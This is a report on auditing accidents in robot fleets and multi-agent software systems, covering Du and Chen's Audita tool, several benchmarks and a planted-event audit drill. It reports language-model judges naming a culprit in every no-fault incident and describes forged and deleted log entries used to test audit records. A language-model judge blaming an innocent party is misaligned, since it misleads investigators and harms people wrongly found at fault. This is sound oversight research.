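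In almost all the failures, a solver and the aggregator shared responsibility, because the aggregator would have stopped the error by doing its duty. Du and Chen report a proportion of 95–98% in each set, but one of their three counts, 43 of 47, is 91%. The three counts total 138 of 145, or 95%. A method that held only one component responsible would have been incomplete in nearly every case.

CulpaBench, a benchmark for physical accidents, simulates a facility with several robots. Its accident patterns are modelled on 42 public records of robot accidents in the United States. They include two sufficient causes, a command that never took effect, an omission and a chain of relayed commands. Audita had an error of 0.000 on all of them. The language-model judges' average errors ranged from 0.303 to 0.343, depending on how they read the log.

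Du and Chen also simulated 300 incidents in which nobody was responsible. Audita assigned no blame in any of them, but the judges named a culprit in every run, even though the prompt offered "NONE" as an answer. This is probably the paper's most useful result for anyone who plans to use a chatbot to analyze accident logs.

The forgery test used the same false entries in a signed record and an unsigned copy. The signed record rejected them, and the error stayed at 0.000. With the unsigned copy, the error rose to 0.365 and an innocent party was blamed in all 450 trials. Deleting entries did affect the signed record, but the reported range always included the true value, and Audita flagged every deletion and named the missing message's author. In 600 further incidents, insiders with valid keys made an innocent party a full cause of the harm, but Audita never found that party at fault.

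### How much the results prove

The paper is a preprint, and Du and Chen acknowledge that they have not tested Audita on physical robots or on a working production system. The perfect scores on CulpaBench need the most caution, because Du and Chen wrote the benchmark and its true answers follow the same definition of responsibility that Audita calculates. An error of 0.000 therefore shows that the program applies the definition correctly, but not that judges, insurers or injured workers would accept that definition.

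The comparison with the language-model judges is also partly a comparison of formats. The judges had to name one culprit, so they could not have reported a shared cause even if they had identified it. They were not asked for degrees of responsibility or given the replays. In Du and Chen's simulations of workers struck because nobody had sent a required halt, the judges blamed an innocent party in 67–100% of runs, but only when the list of candidates omitted the party that had failed to act. The main judge was Qwen2.5-72B, an open-weight model far behind the best available in 2026. A stronger model might also be more likely to answer "NONE".

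Audita's lead over Shapley values is smaller (0.159 against 0.223), with some variation between the three sets of cases. But with the smallest model that Du and Chen tried, Shapley values did better than Audita (0.041 against 0.111).

The forgery result is mainly evidence that signatures help. Any method that rejects unsigned entries would have ignored the same forgeries, so an owner can get most of this benefit from a signed log without adopting the rest of Audita.

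Audita's search is exhaustive, and its computing time doubles with each additional candidate cause. It can handle about eight candidates in one second, so it can put an instant answer on an operator's screen only in simple cases. An investigation has more time. If the doubling continues, 20 candidates would take a little over an hour and 30 about seven weeks. The Orlando show would take too long to analyze if each of the 500 drones counted as a candidate, but an investigator could reduce the number by grouping drones that received the same wrong setting.

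#### Whose standard of duty?

When Du and Chen kept the causal facts fixed and changed only the standard of duty, the finding of fault flipped in 69.8% of cases. They conclude that a verdict must be reported with the standard used to reach it. For anyone judging an accident report, the register of duties therefore deserves at least as much scrutiny as the calculation, because the party that writes the register before the accident largely decides who can be found at fault.

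Suppose Sky Elements had drawn up the register from its own written procedures before the Orlando accident. The register would include the pilot's duties, and Audita could find that he had breached them. But the company had no formal process for an independent check, so the register would contain no duty to carry one out. Audita would find the pilot at fault but would not list the missing check as a cause, because it counts an omission only if it breaks a registered duty. The NTSB's investigators treated the missing check as a major finding. A human investigator therefore has to ask which duties should have existed, and people other than the operator should help to write the register.

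Audita also does not cover some harms, because it needs a condition that becomes true at a particular moment. The strain on a packer who works too fast for two years has no such moment, unless the owner sets a limit on the pace and treats each breach as an incident.

### Who&When and what came after it

The judges in these comparisons come from a benchmark for software agents. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) collected failure logs from 127 systems in which several language-model agents work together. For each failure, annotators marked the agent responsible and the decisive wrong step. The resulting dataset, Who&When, lets researchers measure how well a program finds both.

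The best of the three methods that Zhang and colleagues tried found the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in 14.2%. Some methods did worse than guessing, and the reasoning models o1 and DeepSeek R1 were not good enough for practical use either. Those models are old, so the results are weak evidence of what the best current ones could do.

The labels may be too simple. Du and Chen examined the 184 logs in the benchmark and found that in 58.7% of them, a verifier or coordinator other than the labelled culprit stayed silent during the decisive error. They inferred these agents' duties from their names, so the figure is rough. But it suggests that a program could match the label and still miss another agent that should have stepped in, as the monitoring program should have in the aisle.

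According to Du and Chen, later work has moved from reading logs towards rerunning them. AgenTracer (2025) plants faults in working systems and replays them to train a program that finds the source of a failure. CausalFlow (2026) changes one step at a time to find which changes would have prevented the failure, and turns those changes into repairs. Causal Agent Replay (2026) tests such estimates of cause against artificial cases with known answers. The method of changing one event at a time, listed in the table of errors, comes from the last two papers. It can't detect a harm that had two sufficient causes.

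None of this helps much with a log that nobody can rerun. Who&When contains only such logs, so Du and Chen tested a reduced version of Audita on it, without signatures or replays. All the methods used the same language model:

| Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Judge that reads the whole log at once | 41.3% | 25.5% |
| Judge that goes through it step by step | 51.1% | 30.4% |
| Judge that repeatedly halves the log | 41.8% | 33.7% |
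| Reduced version of Audita | 40.8% | 32.1% |

Du and Chen say this result matches the field's methods, but the step-by-step judge found the right agent about 10 percentage points more often than Audita. An owner who keeps ordinary logs today would therefore not gain accuracy by running Audita on them after an accident.

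## Testing in advance whether a fleet can be audited

Before an accident happens, an owner can test whether its records are good enough by planting a few events in a working fleet and asking an outsider to explain them from the records alone. A similar test has been run with a single machine. Winfield and colleagues planned a series of staged robot accidents with volunteers as victims, witnesses and investigators. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes one in which a volunteer in a powered suit played a warehouse worker who scuffles with a colleague and later drops a box on himself. Two investigators who did not know the script interviewed the cast and read the suit's ethical black box.

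The team had secretly cut the suit's power before the box fell. Every logged value dropped to zero at that moment, so the investigators correctly concluded that the suit had lost power. They were much less sure whether the worker had pushed his colleague, because an unplanned fault had kept the muscle sensors' data out of the log. A buyer who read only the recorder's specification would not have known about this gap.

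### Running the drill

The drill needs a leader who plants the events, staff who run the fleet as usual, and an outsider who has never worked on the fleet.

1. The leader writes down the questions, the right answers and the pass marks, and gives the outsider a hash of the list so that nobody can change it later.
2. The fleet works a normal shift while the leader plants the events. A separate recorder counts all messages on the network, because nobody can count missing entries using only the record that lacks them.
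3. The outsider receives the fleet's record, the software and map versions it refers to, and a description of the formats. The suppliers may not help.
4. The outsider answers each question, cites the entries used, and marks the answer "certain", "probable" or "cannot tell".

The questions below are versions of those that operators, makers and investigators would ask about the late bid.

| Event | How the leader plants it | Question | Right answer |
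|---|---|---|---|
| Late bid | Slows the auctioneer's computer, so that it reads R1's bid of 4 for T1 0.3 seconds after the close | Why is R1 doing T2? | The auctioneer read the bid late and discarded it |
| Stale map | Closes an aisle but leaves R2 with the old map | Why did R2 take longer than it bid? | R2 calculated its bid from the old map |
| Human override | Has the operator swap R1 and R2 by hand | Who changed the assignment, and what did they know? | The operator, with the contents of the screen at the time |
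| Missing log | Removes the auctioneer's receipts for one auction from the outsider's copy | Why did R1 lose this auction? | Cannot tell, because the receipts are missing |
| Robot leaves the network | Switches off R3's radio for two minutes | What did R3 do, and did another robot get its task? | R3 carried on with T3, and no other robot got it |
| Accident with no one at fault | Topples empty boxes in front of R1, too close for it to brake | Which robot or program was at fault? | None |

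The last event is included because people and programs that look for a culprit tend to name one, as Du and Chen's language-model judges did every time.

For the missing log, the leader should prepare two auctions that look identical without the receipts. In one, the network loses R1's bid. In the other, the auctioneer receives the bid in time and ignores it. An outsider who names either cause is guessing, even if the answer is right. *TelemetrySuffBench* (Zhu and Pu, 2026) used such pairs to test five language models on the logs of software agents. Prompts that required sufficient evidence for an answer reduced unsupported answers by 12.5 to 48.6 percentage points for three of the models. The other two still named a single cause every time.

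With planted events, the leader also knows the right answer. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, asked experts to mark the responsible component and the decisive step in 220 failed runs of software agents. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the experts' first judgments scored 0.72 for the component and 0.64 for the step. If the leader used old incidents instead, a "wrong" answer might only reflect a disagreement of this kind between experts.

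The leader still has to define what counts as the cause. Zhu and Pu look for the step where the error began. Chen and colleagues instead name a later checker if it was supposed to catch the error and missed it. If the fleet has a program that compares map versions, both the step where the stale map error began and the program that missed it are defensible answers, so the leader should ask about both.

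### Five measures

The leader can calculate these measures for any fleet that assigns tasks by a written rule:

- **Traceable decisions** = decisions that someone can follow back to all their inputs ÷ all decisions
- **Intact links** = messages whose sending, receipt and references to earlier messages are all in the record ÷ all messages sent
- **Reproduced decisions** = replays that give the recorded decision ÷ all replays attempted
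- **Time to answer** = time of the answer − time when the outsider received the record and the question
- **Confident errors** = wrong answers marked "certain" ÷ all questions

A replay that won't start counts as a failure, and an answer is wrong if it names a cause that the record cannot establish. An outsider who always replied "cannot tell" would make no confident errors, so the leader should also report the share of correct answers.

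The time taken to answer a question is useful only when compared with the deadline of the person who would ask it, so the leader should also put the operator's questions to an operator at the live screen.

### A drill with a high score and a serious failure

The numbers in this example are invented. The fleet makes 200 awards and sends 1,000 messages during the shift. The leader delays R1's bid in six auctions and calculates the first three measures from the full record, before removing any receipts.

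Someone can trace 194 of the 200 awards (97%), 985 of the 1,000 messages have intact links (98.5%), and 190 of 200 replays reproduce the award (95%). The average of these three shares is 96.8%. The outsider's answers are as follows:

| Event | Result | Marked | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late bid | Wrong: "the network lost R1's bid" | Certain | 12 |
| Stale map | Right | Certain | 25 |
| Human override | Right | Certain | 8 |
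| Missing log | Right | Cannot tell | 30 |
| Robot leaves the network | Right | Probable | 40 |
| Accident with no one at fault | Right | Certain | 55 |

Five of the six answers are right (83%), one is a confident error (17%), and the median time is 27.5 minutes.

The six awards that nobody can trace are exactly the six with a late bid. Traceability is therefore 100% for ordinary auctions and zero for auctions with a late bid, which the owner most needs to understand. A longer shift with 2,000 awards and the same six late bids would make the overall score look even better, at 99.7%.

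The replays do not reveal the problem either. The auctioneer discards late bids without logging them, so a replay correctly gives T1 to R2. All ten failed replays involve ties where the record doesn't show how the tie was broken, and each award still satisfied the rule.

The outsider's conclusion was reasonable. R1's log contains the bid, and the auctioneer's entries are numbered without a gap but include no receipt, which would normally mean that the network lost the message. But an owner who acted on this conclusion would replace R1's radio and keep the overloaded computer. The pass mark should therefore apply to each planted event, and one confident error should fail the fleet.

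### What *Auditable Agents* adds

Nian and colleagues propose a broader set of measures for software agents. They define accountability as the goal of establishing whether a system complied and who was responsible, auditability as the property that makes this possible, and auditing as the work of doing it. They divide auditability into five dimensions, each with two measures.

| Dimension | Measures | Possible gap in the fleet |
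|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | Share of relevant actions recorded; share of the necessary fields kept | The log has R1's bid but not its route |
| Lifecycle coverage | Share of phases recorded; total length of the gaps | Nothing covers R3's two minutes off the network |
| Policy checkability | Share of rules that the record can decide; time from a violation until someone can establish it | Without the closing time, nobody can check "lowest bid before the close" |
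| Responsibility attribution | Share of actions with a complete chain of responsibility; average length of the recovered chain | An override names the tablet but not the person |
| Evidence integrity | Level of protection, from none to signed; time needed to verify it | The supplier can edit the auctioneer's log |

The pairs matter because one measure in a pair can be good while the other is poor. Suppose an engineer needs six fields to reconstruct R1's bid: cost, position, battery level, queued tasks, route and map version. If the log includes every bid but keeps only the cost and position, the share of actions recorded is 1, but the share of fields kept is 2/6, or 0.33. Similarly, Nian and colleagues point out that a system that has recorded 90% of its phases may be missing one step or 1,000.

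Nian and colleagues call a run auditable only if seven of the ten measures each reach a threshold, so a high score on one cannot make up for a low score on another. But most of these measures are averages over actions or phases, so a 95% threshold for recorded actions could still let the six late bids through. Planted events are therefore a useful addition. Nian and colleagues also give no guidance on where to set the thresholds, and they have not completely audited any system. Their supporting evidence comes from tools they developed.

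Their most practical proposal is the Auditability Card, a short form on which a supplier discloses:

1. which actions the system records
2. which phases of its work the record covers
3. which rules a program can check from the record
4. how far back the chain of responsibility goes
5. what protects the record from changes
6. what happens when logs are missing or detached from the system.

A buyer can request the card before paying for a drill. Nian and colleagues partly fill one in as an example for Aegis, their program for checking agents' actions before they run. They disclose that Aegis captures only part of the chain when one agent delegates to another, and that it has no built-in way to recover missing logs. An equally frank supplier of an auctioneer would have to write "late bids: not recorded" under the first question. If the supplier writes "all bids" instead, the drill will show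 that the card is wrong.

### From software agents to robots

The card's questions apply to robots with little change, since bids, awards and overrides are messages with senders, inputs and rules. So does the practice of rewarding "cannot tell" when evidence is missing. Four other things do not carry over as easily:

- **One action at a time.** In the runs that Chen and colleagues studied, exactly one component acts at each step, so the steps have a natural order. R1, R2 and R3 act simultaneously, and the drill has to test whether the outsider can establish the order of their messages.
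- **Replay.** An engineer can rerun an auction exactly, but not a wheel slipping on a wet floor. The leader should score replays of decisions separately from simulations of movement.
- **Checks before every action.** Aegis's checks took up to 23.1 ms in 99% of cases. An award can wait that long, but a robot moving at 2 metres per second travels almost 5 cm in that time, so an emergency stop should not have to pass through such a check.
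- **Recovery without logs.** Nian and colleagues report a method that hides statistical marks in agents' text, from which an auditor can later work out who wrote what. A robot's movements contain no such marks.

Nian and colleagues acknowledge that machines with physical effects may need more than their five dimensions. To account for unrecorded influence, a version for fleets should at least add the share of the shift during which every robot's position was recorded.

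### Passing on paper and failing in use

| Weakness | Why it looks fine on paper | Sign in the drill |
|---|---|---|
| Logs are full but unlinked | Every component has a detailed log | The outsider quickly sees that something went wrong but matches bids to auctions by time and cost |
| The recorder stops with the robot | The robot has a black box | After a power cut, the log ends or fills with zeros, and nobody can tell whether the robot or the recorder failed |
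| Nobody kept the old versions | Every entry has a version number | A replay of yesterday's auction works, but one from before the last update does not |
| Nobody is responsible for the joint record | Every supplier has agreed to keep logs | The outsider asks for one record and receives four files, on different days |

Unlinked logs are hard to spot because they work well for everyday monitoring. Zhu and Pu planted errors early in software agents' work that had visible effects only later, much as a stale map does. They then reduced the logs to the fields that common monitoring formats can hold. Given these reduced logs, five models still detected failures almost perfectly, with scores of 99.5% or more, but found the step where the error began in at most 0.5% of cases. With the full logs, they found it in 33.8% to 97.2% of cases, depending on the model. When Zhu and Pu removed only the content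 of decisions, every model scored zero, partly because the experiment was designed so that pairs of logs were identical without that content. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) calls this weakness "audit opacity" and recommends shared identifiers that also let an auditor see which records are missing.

To test the recorder, the leader should cut a robot's power as well as its radio. After the exoskeleton drill, the investigators recommended a "heartbeat", a regular entry confirming that the robot has power and is working. In a fleet, the recorder also needs its own battery and heartbeat. If both heartbeats stop together, the outsider still cannot tell what failed.

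Chen and colleagues measured how much missing inputs and settings reduce an investigator's accuracy. With complete logs, their standard method found the responsible component in 66% of cases and the decisive step in 30%. Without the inputs, the instructions and the system's configuration, it found them in 54% and 17%. Even with complete logs, the method failed to find the decisive step in 70% of cases, so a full record does not guarantee correct answers.

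The contract has to specify who is responsible for the joint record. Under guidance on software agents from an international meeting that Singapore organised in May 2026, developers should build the logging, and the organisations that deploy agents should configure and protect it. Where several organisations take part, whoever operates the orchestration layer, the software that coordinates the agents, has to keep the audit trails coherent. In the example, that is the operator of the auctioneer. This is a sensible default if someone else holds the signed hashes, because every bid and award passes through the auctioneer. A fleet without an auctioneer has no obvious candidate, so the owner must name one. According to Nian and colleagues, how several parties can reach a joint verdict when none of them holds the whole record is still an open problem.

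### A minimum version for small fleets

An owner of three robots could reasonably object that a full drill takes several people several days and costs more than the late bids ever will. Nian and colleagues answer a similar objection by recommending selective recording and noting that Aegis's checks usually take a few milliseconds. That addresses computing time, but a small owner's main cost is staff.

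The exoskeleton drill suggests that the cost can be modest, since the team staged the accident and its investigation in one day with two investigators. A small fleet could manage with less:

- Ask each supplier to complete the Auditability Card.
- Delay one bid, cut the power to one robot during a task, and remove one set of receipts from the outsider's copy.
- Ask someone from another site or a customer's staff to explain the three events from the record.
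- Recalculate ten awards in a spreadsheet, including one from before the last software update.
- Write down who must deliver the joint record, and how soon.

This test would take two people roughly a day. It can't measure rare failures, because even if all ten awards come out right, the true failure rate could be as high as 26% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). But most of the weaknesses in the table are built into the system and appear every time. An auctioneer that discards late bids without logging them will do so on the first attempt, so one planted late bid is enough to reveal the problem.

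Suppliers could carry more of the cost by running the full drill once for each software version and giving every buyer the results. Each site would still need the short version, because clocks, storage periods and contracts differ between sites. If robots share aisles with people, the drill should also include the accident with no one at fault, even for a fleet of only three robots.
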